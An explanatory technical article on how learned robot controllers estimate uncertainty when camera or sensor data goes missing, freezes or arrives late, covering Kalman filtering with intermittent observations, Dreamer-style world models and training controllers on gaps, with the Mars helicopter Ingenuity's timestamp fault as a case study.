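# Uncertainty estimation in learned controllers when sensor observations are missing or stale

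## How a controller acts when its sensor data is missing or old

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into actions and is trained on data rather than written by hand. Such programs can run robot arms, walking robots and small aircraft. The controller repeatedly reads the sensors and issues a command, but on a real machine the readings may be missing or out of date. A hand may cover a lens, a cable may work loose, a network may drop packets, or a busy processor may deliver an image late. Until current readings return, the controller acts on an increasingly outdated estimate of where things are. Researchers want to know how to maintain good control during that time, and whether the machine can reliably quantify how wrong its estimate has become.

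An ordinary software bug can make sensor data missing or old. CBS News reported that Ford recalled 1,075,299 vehicles in 2025 over a software problem in the rear-view display. The recall papers published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describe a single bug that can leave the image frozen, missing or delayed. A driver who sees a black screen will probably turn round and look, but one who sees a frozen picture of an empty driveway may keep reversing.

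### State, observation and belief

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a cup when its camera feed stops for two seconds. The simulated arms in *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran at 20 commands a second. At that rate, the arm must carry out 40 commands before the next image arrives.

The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the joint angles, the position of the cup, and whether the cup is sliding. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver at one time step, here an image and perhaps the joint angles. The *policy* is the function that picks the action. The standard formal description of this set-up is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step, the sensors produce an observation $o_t$ with probability $O(o_t \mid s_t)$, and after the action $a_t$ the state changes from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ with probability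 $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The controller receives $o_t$ but not $s_t$. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) argues that competent behaviour therefore needs an internal *belief*, a probability distribution over possible states, and a way to update it.

The update has two halves. The controller first pushes the old belief through the dynamics, then reweights the result by how well each state explains the new observation:

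$$\bar b_t(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s \mid s', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s'), \qquad b_t(s) \propto O(o_t \mid s)\, \bar b_t(s).$$

A Kalman filter does exactly this for linear systems with Gaussian noise. When the camera stops, there is no $o_t$, so the second half of the update drops out, and the belief after two seconds is the result of forty consecutive predictions. The belief usually widens during that time, but it can also narrow. For example, a marble rolling into a bowl ends up at the bottom, so a belief about its position should narrow even without new images. A good uncertainty estimate therefore can't depend only on the time since the last image.

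### Four ways to lose data

Missing sensor data is easiest to handle when it is flagged. For example, when the camera driver reports a timeout, the software switches to prediction. Many drivers instead fill the missing image with zeros, which is worse. A one-line test can catch an all-black frame, but a policy without that test processes the frame like any other image. Suh and colleagues tested this on π0.5 and GR00T, two vision-language-action models (networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands). Both models almost always succeeded with normal images, but with the wrist camera black from the start, they completed 13.1% and 12.2% of their tasks, respectively. Some of the policies immediately began closing the gripper with no object in it.

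A frozen sensor silently repeats its last value. Each repeated camera frame is a real image of the scene, so a controller cannot tell from a single image whether it is current or old. Suh and colleagues found success rates of 0 to 3.6% with a frozen wrist camera. They also compared the direction of the arm's commands with the direction under normal images, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). The median was 0.99 to 1.00 for the first 20 steps, so for about a second the arm's movements showed no sign of the fault. A couple of seconds later, in steps 50 to 79, the median had fallen to between −0.10 and 0.07, which means the commands bore almost no relation to the normal ones. The movements were also rougher with a frozen wrist camera than with a black one, and π0.5 knocked other objects out of place in 42.7% of episodes with the frozen camera, compared with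 5.3% with the black one.

*Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) seems to show the opposite. The faults came in short bursts, and blank frames were by far the most damaging. With two of every seven inputs blank, success on one task fell from 1.00 to 0.510, while freezing the camera for the whole burst lowered success by at most 0.08. The policies and tasks differ, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but both results are probably right, because a blank frame does harm immediately while a frozen frame does almost none until the scene no longer matches it.

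To detect a frozen sensor, a controller needs memory of earlier readings. Suh and colleagues used a check that fires when an image exactly repeats the previous one. This is sensible for cameras, because sensor noise makes two identical frames very unlikely, but it is a poor test for a joint encoder on an arm that is standing still, where repeats are normal. Other checks compare the image with the commanded motion. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a separate monitor that does this and brought every episode with a frozen feed to a safe stop. Giving the policy a flag that marks an image as old may not be enough alone. When Suh and colleagues added such flags to training on older images, success with a frozen wrist camera went from 2% to 10% of 50 episodes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

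Observations can also arrive late or in the wrong order. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) models this by giving each observation its own random delay, so a time step may bring several observations or none. Under partial observability, the controller can't simply discard observations older than the newest one it holds, as it could if each observation revealed the full state. The paper's example is a quantity that depends on whether some event has happened an odd or an even number of times. One missing observation makes the belief fifty-fifty. When that observation finally arrives, the controller can recover the answer, but only if it kept the later observations in a buffer and reruns its estimate from the point of the gap. This requires timestamps, because an old image looks no different from a new one.

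In the last case, one sensor fails while others keep working. The arm may still have a second camera and *proprioception*, its sense of its own joints and gripper. These help less than one would hope. With the scene camera black, proprioception raised π0.5's success rate from 12.7% to 23.3%. With that camera frozen, the gain was 1.4 percentage points. When Suh and colleagues erased only the objects from the wrist camera's view, success fell to 2.7% or less, although the other camera still showed the objects. A working sensor does make it possible in principle to detect the failure, because if the joint readings show motion but the picture never changes, one of them must be wrong. The low scores under freezing suggest that these policies made little use of this contradiction.

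### Hold, wait or predict

The simplest response to missing sensor data is to hold the last value and treat it as current. A robot arm reaching for a cup would then plan its motion from where its hand was at the last reading to where the cup was. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, describes such a "memoryless" agent as blind to the delay, and points out that the environment appears to the agent to behave inconsistently, because the same observation and action lead to different results at different times.

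The cautious alternative is for the controller to wait, issuing null commands until data returns. This works for a robot arm over a table where nothing else moves, but not for a helicopter. Karamzade and colleagues note that even braking may be the wrong move for a car with an obstacle ahead.

The controller can instead predict forward, using a model of how the world responds to its actions. Karamzade and colleagues compared all three approaches on simulated manipulation tasks with a limit of 50 steps per attempt. The figures are average success rates.

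| Task | Delay in steps | Wait | Hold last value | Predict forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 0 to 5 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| | about 20 | not run | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Close a drawer | 0 to 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | about 20 | not run | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slide a plate | 0 to 5 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| | about 20 | not run | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Reach a point | 0 to 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
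| | about 20 | not run | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Holding works well for short delays, and also for long ones when a drawer only needs a push. Prediction is worth using when the delay is a large share of the task. Each predicted step starts from the previous predicted step, so small errors accumulate, which Karamzade and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method. This may partly explain the plate result at long delays (0.45, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.33). The output doesn't reveal the accumulated error, because the model returns a definite-looking state at step forty just as it did at step one.

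### What a recurrent state-space model computes

Much of the research on learned prediction uses the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). It is a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the next state or observation from the current state and an action. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the RSSM and suggested thinking of it as a non-linear Kalman filter. The RSSM became the core of the Dreamer family of agents, and new robots still use it. For example, *DWMP* (2026) builds on it to get a humanoid over obstacles.

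The RSSM keeps its own compressed version of the state in two parts, a memory $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$. In the notation of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the paper on the third Dreamer, one time step goes like this:

1. A recurrent network updates the memory from the previous step and the last action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. Nothing here is random.
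2. From the memory alone, the model computes the *prior*, $p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$, its distribution for the random part before it has seen the current image.
3. The image $x_t$ arrives, and an encoder computes the *posterior*, $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. The model draws a sample $z_t$ from it.
4. The policy chooses an action from $h_t$ and $z_t$ together.

When no image arrives, the model cannot perform step 3. Instead, it draws $\hat z_t$ from the prior, passes it to the policy, and feeds it back into step 1 in place of the real $z_t$. It does this forty times over the two-second gap, producing an *open-loop prediction*, a forecast that runs on its own output. The network does not switch to the prior by itself, so if the camera driver supplies a frozen frame, the encoder will compute a posterior from it. Karamzade and colleagues had to write the rule in explicitly, using the posterior for every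 time step whose observation has arrived and the prior for all others.

The model combines deterministic and random parts because neither is enough alone. Hafner and Lillicrap's team found that purely random transitions make it hard to remember anything for many steps, and that a purely deterministic network cannot represent several possible futures. When sensor data is missing, an arm needs the deterministic part to remember where the cup was and the random part to allow that the cup may have moved.

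Training pulls the prior towards the posterior by including in the loss the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. At run time, the same quantity can measure *surprise*, how far a new observation moves the estimate from what the model predicted. During a total gap there is no posterior, so surprise can't be measured. The training term also compares prior and posterior only one step ahead. Hafner and colleagues saw in 2018 that a model of limited capacity can be the best available at one-step prediction but not at many steps. They devised a multi-step loss to fix this, though their final agent turned out not to need it. The third Dreamer learns its behaviour on imagined sequences of 16 steps. Hafner and colleagues also show it predicting 45 video frames from five, given the actions but no images in between. The predicted frames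 are impressive illustrations, but they give no measurement of how the error grew.

A running agent carries less uncertainty through a gap than the word "belief" suggests, because it typically holds only one sampled $z_t$, a single guess at the state. The prior's spread at step forty describes how uncertain the next step is *given* the guesses already made, and leaves out the chance that those guesses were wrong. Recovering the full spread takes many samples run side by side, known as particles. Karamzade and colleagues tried several particles and saw no significant gain in performance over one, so they mostly used one. That is a reasonable choice for control, but an error bar on the state requires many particles.

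### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. First, someone may bump the table during the two seconds, and more training data would not help the model predict that. Uncertainty like this, which comes from randomness or hidden information, is called *aleatoric*. Second, the cup may be full of water when every cup in training was empty. This uncertainty is called *epistemic* because it comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data could remove it.

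*ELVIS* (2026) states that the random part of an RSSM is meant to represent aleatoric uncertainty. If the network was trained only on empty cups, nothing in the training forces the prior to widen for a full one, so it can produce a narrow distribution around the wrong place. The 2018 paper listed such overconfident predictions outside the training data as a known difficulty of learned models. A model is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that its 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time.

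### Ingenuity's sixth flight

On 22 May 2021, NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity had a sensing fault in flight, which its chief pilot, Håvard Grip, describes in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. Ingenuity tracked its motion by adding up accelerations and rotation rates from an inertial sensor. Errors in this sum grow quickly, so a downward-facing camera took images 30 times a second to correct them. For each image, the navigation software read the timestamp, predicted where features on the ground should appear at that moment, and used the mismatch to correct its estimates of position, velocity and attitude.

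About 54 seconds into the flight, near the end of a 150-metre leg at 4 metres per second, a glitch lost one image and left every later image with the wrong timestamp. The wrong timestamps mattered far more than the lost image. At that speed, a timestamp error of one frame interval would make the ground appear about 13 centimetres from its predicted position. The software kept correcting for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth for the rest of the flight, tilting by more than 20 degrees.

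Grip, Lam and colleagues explain in *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter* that if estimates from the navigation computer stopped arriving, Ingenuity's flight computer would coast on the last one, and that 50 missing packets in a row (a tenth of a second) would trigger an emergency landing. On flight six the data kept arriving, so neither safeguard was triggered. NASA credits the helicopter's survival to a generous stability margin and to the software ignoring the camera in the final phase of descent, a design choice made for another reason. Once the software did so, Ingenuity stopped oscillating, levelled out and landed within about 5 metres of its target.

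Ingenuity's estimator was a hand-written extended Kalman filter with no learned parts. A standard RSSM would be no safer from this fault, because its equations contain no timestamp. Any image that arrives at step $t$ updates the posterior as if it had been taken at step $t$.

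## The case for an explicit state filter

At every time step, a Kalman filter such as Ingenuity's stores an estimate of the state and a variance, the expected squared error of that estimate. Supporters of explicit filters want learned controllers to do the same. They argue that the estimator should have a built-in equation for how uncertainty grows and shrinks, because a network trained only to predict images or earn reward may never learn to estimate its uncertainty accurately. The filter then needs no separate method for handling a sensing gap, because it keeps predicting and skips the update for each missing observation.

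### The Kalman recursion in one dimension

Suppose the state is a single number $x_t$, such as the lean of a pole that a robot is balancing. Each time step multiplies it by $a$ and adds a random disturbance $w_t$ with variance $q$. The sensor reads it with noise $v_t$ of variance $r$:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t.$$

A small lean grows by itself when $a$ is above 1, as in a falling pole, and shrinks when $a$ is below 1, like the motion of a marble settling in a bowl.

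The filter holds an estimate $m$ with variance $P$. The prediction step moves both forward:

$$m^- = a m, \qquad P^- = a^2 P + q.$$

When an observation $y$ arrives, the update step moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + r}, \qquad m = m^- + K(y - m^-), \qquad P = (1-K)P^-.$$

The *gain* $K$ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the sensor, and close to 0 in the opposite case. Motor commands don't appear here because a command with a known effect shifts the state and the estimate equally, which leaves the error unchanged.

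*Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) derives the filter update for a missing observation $y$. It replaces $y with a dummy observation whose noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then lets $\sigma^2$ go to infinity. The gain goes to zero, so the estimate and its variance stay where the prediction step left them. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, no other estimator has a smaller expected squared error, so skipping the update is optimal when an observation is missing. During a gap, the variance follows $P' = a^2P + q$ at each step.

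In this example, $a = 1.1$, $q = 0.01$, and the sensor stops when the filter's variance is $P = 0.01$, a standard deviation of 0.10. (A sensor with $r$ of about 0.018 would hold the variance at that level if every observation arrived.) The table compares this filter's reported standard deviation with the output of a second filter that is identical except that it wrongly uses $a = 1.0$. Both start from an estimate of 1.

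| Blind steps | Correct filter: standard deviation | Wrong filter: standard deviation | Wrong filter: error of the mean | Error in reported standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 1.59 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 1.60 | 0.46 | 5.73 | 12.5 |

The first filter shows the approach at its best. Its variance equation contains no observations, so an engineer can calculate the variance before the machine is switched on. If the controller has to stop once the standard deviation exceeds 0.3, it can act without observations for at most four steps. The equation covers gaps of any length, including lengths absent from any training data. The filter also recovers quickly after a gap. Its gain is 0.55 when observations arrive at every step, but 0.96 for the first observation after ten steps without one,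 so it discards nearly all of its outdated prediction. An estimator with the gain fixed at 0.55 would remove only about half of the error. Sinopoli and colleagues compared the two designs and found that the fixed gain always does worse.

The second filter's standard deviation also grows, but far too slowly. After ten steps the true state averages $1.1^{10} = 2.59$, while the estimate is still 1. The filter's 90% interval runs from 0.45 to 1.55 and would contain the true state about 4% of the time. The first observation after the gap would typically land about five standard deviations from the prediction, which would reveal the error, but by then the controller has acted on ten bad estimates.

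Engineers often raise $q$ to cover errors in the model. In this example, raising it from 0.01 to about 0.25 would make the reported standard deviation match the error of 1.59 at ten steps. But the standard deviation would then be much too large after one step, at 0.51, and much too small after twenty, at 2.25. No single value of $q$ is right for every gap length, because added noise makes the standard deviation grow roughly with the square root of time, while the error from a wrong $a$ grows exponentially.

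An explicit filter also needs a signal showing which observations are missing. If the sensor freezes at a reading of 1 and the correct filter ($a = 1.1$) keeps updating, its reported standard deviation stays at 0.10 because it treats each repeated reading as new evidence. After ten steps its estimate is 1.09 and the true state averages 2.59, an error of fifteen reported standard deviations. The frozen reading harms calibration more than the wrong model did. Sinopoli and colleagues assume that the filter receives an arrival flag at every time step, and their optimality result holds only with that flag. The filter does not require the average arrival rate.

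### How many observations are enough

Networks often lose single observations at random. Sinopoli and colleagues studied this case by letting each observation arrive independently with probability $p$. The variance then becomes random itself, since it depends on which observations happened to arrive. They proved that for an unstable system its expected value stays bounded only when $p$ is above a critical value. In the one-dimensional case, the critical value is

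$$p_c = 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

For $a = 1.1$ this is about 17%, so roughly one observation in six is enough. For $a = 2$ it is 75%.

The formula comes from multiplying a growing exponential by a shrinking one. After $j$ missed observations in a row, the variance has grown by a factor of about $a^{2j}$, and the probability of missing that many is proportional to $(1-p)^j$. The expected variance is therefore a sum of terms proportional to $[a^2(1-p)]^j$. The sum is finite only if $a^2(1-p)$ is less than 1. With $a = 1.1$, that product is 0.97 when 20% of observations arrive and 1.03 when 15% do.

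Real machines have many state variables, and for these the 2004 paper usually gave only an upper and a lower bound on the critical value. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, proved that the lower bound is exact for most systems. In this bound, $a$ is replaced by the growth factor of the fastest-growing part of the state (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that moves the state forward). The critical value doesn't depend on the noise levels, so a better camera would reduce the error while the variance is bounded but would not let the filter tolerate more losses.

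Some systems need many more observations than this formula predicts. In an example from Mo and Sinopoli, two quantities double at every step, one of them also changes sign each time, and a single sensor reads only their sum. Observations at even steps reveal the sum of the two starting values, while observations at odd steps reveal the difference. The filter needs both, so losing several odd-step observations in a row makes its estimate of the difference worse, even if every even-step observation arrives. The critical arrival rate is therefore about 94%, not the 75% the formula gives. Park and Sahai (2013), in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, traced the problem to this kind of periodicity and found the exact threshold for general systems. They also found an easy fix. Taking the readings at slightly irregular times removes the periodicity, so the simple formula holds again.

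Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, argued that the threshold depends partly on how one measures error. Squaring the error gives enormous weight to rare, very long gaps. If one averages the absolute error instead, it grows as $|a|^j$ over a gap of $j$ steps, while the probability of such a gap shrinks as $(1-p)^j$, so the critical value falls to $1 - 1/|a|$, or 9% for $a = 1.1$. Under a third measure, a standard distance between Gaussian distributions, there is no threshold. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, support this reading. They proved that the variance settles into a fixed probability distribution at any arrival rate above zero, although below the threshold that distribution has no finite mean.

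Censi seems to be right that the probability of the error exceeding a tolerable limit is more useful for a robot than the expected variance. The same recursion supplies both. An error of a kilometre is no worse than an error of a metre if either would make the robot fall over. In the running example, the filter is at least ten steps into a gap 11% of the time when 20% of observations arrive, and 20% of the time when 15% arrive. The 2004 threshold lies between those two arrival rates, but how often the robot is badly lost does not change abruptly there.

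The threshold results also assume independent losses, which may be reasonable for a congested network but not for a loose cable. Park and Sahai note that observations can also go missing because something blocks the sensor, and a hand over a lens blocks many frames in a row. The average arrival rate is irrelevant to the two-second camera failure, which lasts forty steps. By the end of the failure, the recursion gives a standard deviation of 10.9, more than a hundred times the starting value.

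### From written filters to learned ones

Nobody can write down $a$, $q$ and $r$ for a robot arm that tracks a cup with a camera, so researchers train networks to supply them and keep the Kalman equations. *Learning World Models With Hierarchical Temporal Abstractions* (2024) traces the early steps. The Backprop Kalman Filter of 2016 trained an encoder to turn each image into a reading and a variance for that reading, but it still needed a known motion model. The Recurrent Kalman Network of 2019 also learned the motion model, and it simplified the filter's matrices so that each update needs only ordinary divisions.

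Both were trained to estimate states, so, unlike Dreamer, neither could generate future sequences for training a controller. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a learned Kalman filter that could generate them. They first asked whether the RSSM, Dreamer's world model, learns the right amount of randomness.

### Why RSSM training overestimates randomness

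During training, the whole recorded sequence is available, so later observations can correct the estimate of an earlier state. Statisticians call this *smoothing*. The RSSM doesn't do it. Its posterior for each step depends only on observations up to that step, and the part of its training loss that shapes the transition model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z_{t-1} \mid o_{\le t-1},\, a_{\le t-2})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

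The earlier state $z_{t-1}$ is sampled from a distribution that does not depend on the new observation $o_t$. If $o_t$ shows that the earlier estimate was wrong, training cannot revise that estimate. It can lower the loss only by making the transition model $p$ assign more probability to a jump from the wrong old state to the right new one.

Becker and Neumann illustrate this with a person who holds a box and says there is a hamster inside. The box opens and a cat jumps out. The sensible conclusion is that the person lied, but a learner under the RSSM's assumptions has to keep its original belief in the hamster, so it learns that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. It mistakes its own earlier error for randomness in the world and therefore overestimates aleatoric uncertainty.

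They then measured the effect on a simple system whose true parameters were known, with a four-dimensional state that oscillates and slowly dies down and a transition variance of 0.01. They trained a model on 1,000 sequences of 50 steps to learn the transition matrix and the variance, with everything else fixed at its true value. Training with smoothing recovered the correct variance, while training with the RSSM's loss produced a much larger one and a transition matrix about ten times further from the truth. Smoothing worked equally well with exact Kalman equations and with a neural network in their place, so the choice of network doesn't explain the result.

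Gaps in the observations should make this worse. As Becker and Neumann point out, the estimate drifts a little at every step without an observation, and the RSSM has to attribute the whole discrepancy to the last transition before the new observation. Smoothing can spread it over all the transitions since the previous observation. But a large variance for each step does not guarantee wide intervals later, because an RSSM's predicted spread can also shrink over long predictions.

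The overestimate is useful because the RSSM's inflated $q$, in the terms of the worked example, covers some of the errors in its learned model. When Becker and Neumann added smoothing to the RSSM and changed nothing else, the agents performed worse. On a task that requires catching a ball in a cup, the average score of one type of agent fell from 783 to 233 out of 1,000. The original model's uncertainty was the wrong kind, but without it nothing protected the controller from overconfident predictions.

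### The Variational Recurrent Kalman Network

Becker and Neumann therefore designed a new model, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN). Its state consists of 230 numbers, and for each of them it runs the one-dimensional filter described above. One time step goes like this:

1. An encoder network turns the image into 230 readings, each with its own noise variance. If the image doesn't show the cup, the encoder can give a high variance to the readings that depend on it.
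2. The Kalman update combines each reading with the prediction, using the gain formula.
3. A second network takes the updated estimates and the action, and outputs the multiplier $a$, an offset and the noise $q$ for each number.
4. The prediction step moves every estimate and variance forward.

The model skips the first two steps when an image is missing, and repeats the update for each sensor when several report at once. During training, a backward pass revises the earlier estimates using the standard smoothing equations. These equations have no parameters to learn, so the smoothed estimates can be good only if the filtered estimates are good. The agent has only the filtered estimates when it acts.

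The model uses *Monte Carlo dropout* to represent epistemic uncertainty, randomly switching off parts of the transition network so that repeated predictions differ. On a pole swing-up task, Dreamer agents with the VRKN scored 819 with dropout and 442 without it, compared with 837 for the RSSM. Without dropout, correct filter equations were not enough for good control because their coefficients were still learned estimates.

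Two details limit how much the VRKN's variance can reflect during a gap. First, Becker and Neumann switched dropout off when they evaluated the agents. The variance during evaluation therefore covers randomness and sensor noise, but not the chance that the network has learned the wrong dynamics, which was the problem with the filter that used $a = 1.0$. Second, they limited every multiplier to between 0.1 and 0.99 to keep training stable. A variance that follows $P' = a^2P + q$ with $a$ at most 0.99 levels off at no more than about fifty times the largest $q$. The offset has no such limit, so the estimate can follow a pole that is falling faster and faster while the variance stays bounded. The decoder that turns the state back into images might turn a small variance into a large one, but the filter equations don't ensure this.

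### Tests with missing and partial observations

On standard simulated tasks, where every image arrives and almost nothing is random, agents with the VRKN and the RSSM scored about the same. Becker and Neumann then made four of the tasks harder by adding random disturbances to the actions and degrading the observations.

In the occlusion tests, discs drifted across the image or wide walls slid over it. The walls more closely resemble a sensing gap because they hide the same region for many frames. With walls, the VRKN had a higher average score than the RSSM on all four tasks, for example 704 against 602 for a walking figure. With discs, it was ahead on three. Judging by its reconstructed images, the VRKN often estimated the state much better than its modest lead in control suggests. In the cup task, for example, it placed the ball roughly correctly in scenes where the RSSM lost track of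 it.

The most relevant test supplied an image only once every four to eight steps, and every model received a flag that marked missing images. The RSSM took the flag as an extra input. One version of the VRKN did the same, and another skipped the update when an image was missing. The table gives average scores with standard errors for the version of the test with random disturbances.

| Task | RSSM, flag as input | VRKN, update skipped | VRKN, flag as input |
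|---|---|---|---|
| Run (cheetah) | 302 ± 20 | 431 ± 19 | 502 ± 13 |
| Walk (two-legged figure) | 117 ± 13 | 331 ± 31 | 360 ± 26 |
| Swing up a pole | 558 ± 58 | 595 ± 22 | 515 ± 33 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 203 ± 32 | 633 ± 64 | 767 ± 21 |

The VRKN was far ahead on three of the four tasks, so the filter structure does seem to help when images are missing. But in the last column, feeding in the flag worked about as well, which weakens the strict position that a missing observation must be a skipped update. The encoder probably learned to give the placeholder input a very large variance. That would drive the gain towards zero, as in the derivation with the dummy observation, so the network would have learned to skip the update.

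The results are weaker evidence for explicit uncertainty than they appear. The VRKN differs from the RSSM in its Kalman update, its training loss, its use of dropout and its lack of a deterministic memory, and the missing-image test doesn't separate the effects of these differences. All the models also trained on the same pattern of gaps used in the test, so the scores don't show how well the filter works during a gap of forty steps. Becker and Neumann judged the agents by reward and did not check how often the true state fell inside the model's intervals. Even with the filter, the VRKN agent's score on the walking task without disturbances fell from 952 with every image to 296 with an image every four to eight steps.

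In the last set of tests, the agents also received proprioception at every step. In the cup task, they always received the position of the cup but had to find the ball in occasional images. This is common on real robots, whose joint sensors usually run much faster than their cameras. Without disturbances, the extra readings raised the VRKN's walking score from 296 to 747 and the RSSM's from 139 to 733, which removed most of the filter's advantage on this task. On the pole task, where the agent received the position of the cart but not the angle of the pole, the VRKN scored 691 and the RSSM 441. The filter seems to matter most when the remaining sensors do not measure what the controller needs to estimate.

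### What the filter costs, and its successors

The Kalman equations take little compute. Becker and Neumann report that smoothing adds little to the training time, most of which goes to processing the images. The VRKN loses more time because it has to work through a sequence one step at a time, since the coefficients for each step depend on the estimate from the step before. In *KalMamba*, Becker, Freymuth and Neumann (2024) measured this on a walking task. With training sequences of 256 steps, the VRKN had finished 650,000 of its 1 million steps when a 24-hour limit ran out. The RSSM is also sequential, and its training time also grows in proportion to the sequence length.

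KalMamba removes the bottleneck by computing all the coefficients in advance with Mamba, a fast network for sequences. Because the filter's steps are then linear with known coefficients, a graphics processor can combine them in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, so the computing time grows roughly with the logarithm of the sequence length. In small experiments by Becker and colleagues, KalMamba almost matched the VRKN on tasks with noisy observations and actions, and was slightly worse than the older models on ordinary images. They did not test it with missing observations. KalMamba also keeps a limit of 0.99 on its multipliers, so its variance has the same kind of ceiling.

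A Gaussian filter is also limited in what it can represent, because a Gaussian has a single peak. If a cup has slid either left or right behind an obstacle, a Gaussian belief about its position has to be centred in the middle, where the cup is not. Learned filters can avoid this to some extent, because their state is an internal code that a network translates into positions. But the VRKN treats the 230 numbers as independent, so it loses a useful property of the full Kalman filter. When a robot loses track of an object, errors in the object's estimated position and speed grow together, and a full filter can use a single position reading to correct both.

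Luis (2024), in *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, turned the Kalman filter into a standard network layer that runs in parallel and can replace the recurrent layer in an agent with no world model. It outperformed other kinds of memory on problems where a good decision depends on how uncertain the state is. Luis trained the layer end to end to maximise reward. This makes it easy to use but gives up part of the argument for an explicit filter, because the training favours a variance that leads to good actions, whether or not it matches the actual error.

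Work on learned filters has continued outside reinforcement learning, much of it based on KalmanNet, a design that keeps the predict and update steps but uses a recurrent network to output the gain. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) extends this design to systems with unknown dynamics by learning the prediction step as well. It also describes Bayesian-KalmanNet, a variant designed to quantify uncertainty. A standard Kalman filter already tracks its variance because it needs the variance to compute the gain, but a network that outputs the gain directly can produce good estimates without computing how wrong they are likely to be.

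## The case for training controllers on gaps and delays

Researchers who train controllers on missing and late data think a controller can do without the variance that a Kalman filter computes. They argue that uncertainty matters only through its effect on the controller's actions. If braking is the right response to half a second without images, a drone that has flown through thousands of such gaps in simulation, and crashed in some of them, will learn to brake, whether or not its network represents a variance. This training also directly optimises success at the task, which is what an engineer cares about.

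### Observational dropout

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) tested an early and rather extreme version of this idea in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*. Their method, *observational dropout*, gave the controller the real observation at each time step only with a fixed probability. The rest of the time, the controller received the output of a small neural network, the internal model, whose inputs were the previous observation (real or generated) and the last action. The controller received no indication of which observations were real.

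In one study, the policy and the internal model were trained together using only the task reward. No part of the training objective measured the model's prediction accuracy, but it became a rough predictor anyway. The controller could swing up a pole on a cart and balance it when it saw only one observation in ten, and it succeeded about half the time when it saw one in twenty. At one in ten, there is a 1.5% chance after each observation that the next forty will all be missing, so the training included some gaps of at least forty steps, the length of the robot arm's two-second camera failure. In a racing game played from images, the controller could still drive round the track with 70% of the frames removed.

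The predictions were wrong in ways that barely affected the task. In one internal model of the pole, the balance point was slightly off vertical. In a grid world where the agent collected apples and avoided fires, a typical model had learned what happens when the agent moves down or right, but not up or left. Freeman and colleagues also showed why such errors can be harmless, using the simpler task of balancing a pole that starts nearly upright. A controller designed with the wrong dynamics will often still balance the real pole. This is good evidence that control doesn't always require accurate prediction, let alone an accurate error bar, though balancing an upright pole is one of the easiest control tasks.

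However, training must withhold observations often enough that the controller needs its internal model. When real observations arrived more often, the controller could do the task without the model, so the model never learned the dynamics.

### Delay-Aware Dreamer

Freeman and colleagues' internal model starts afresh at every real observation. That works for a cart and pole, where each observation contains all the positions and speeds. It doesn't work for a robot that has to combine several camera images, some of which arrive late. Karamzade and colleagues built Delay-Aware Dreamer for this case, using the RSSM as its memory. At each time step, the agent does the following:

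1. It puts newly arrived observations into a buffer, sorted by timestamp.
2. It loads its last saved state, which comes from the last step before the first missing observation.
3. It steps forward from there to the present, using the posterior where an observation has arrived and the prior where one is missing.
4. It acts on the result. It then moves the saved state forward to just before the earliest observation that is still missing, and deletes the observations it no longer needs.

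Suppose that at step 10, the agent has every observation except 7 and 10, and its saved state is from step 6. It uses the prior for step 7, the posterior for steps 8 and 9, and the prior for step 10. If observation 7 arrives at step 11, the agent goes back to step 6 and recomputes steps 7 to 9 with the posterior, because its estimates for steps 8 and 9 relied on a guess about step 7. It then uses the prior for steps 10 and 11, and the saved state moves to step 9. The buffer never holds more observations than the maximum delay, but the computing time for each step grows in proportion to that delay.

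Training needs only small changes. After each episode, the agent waits for the late observations and stores the complete sequence in order, along with the delays. The world model trains on this sequence as if nothing had been late. The agent then uses the recorded delays to reconstruct which observations had arrived by each moment, and the policy trains on beliefs formed from only those observations.

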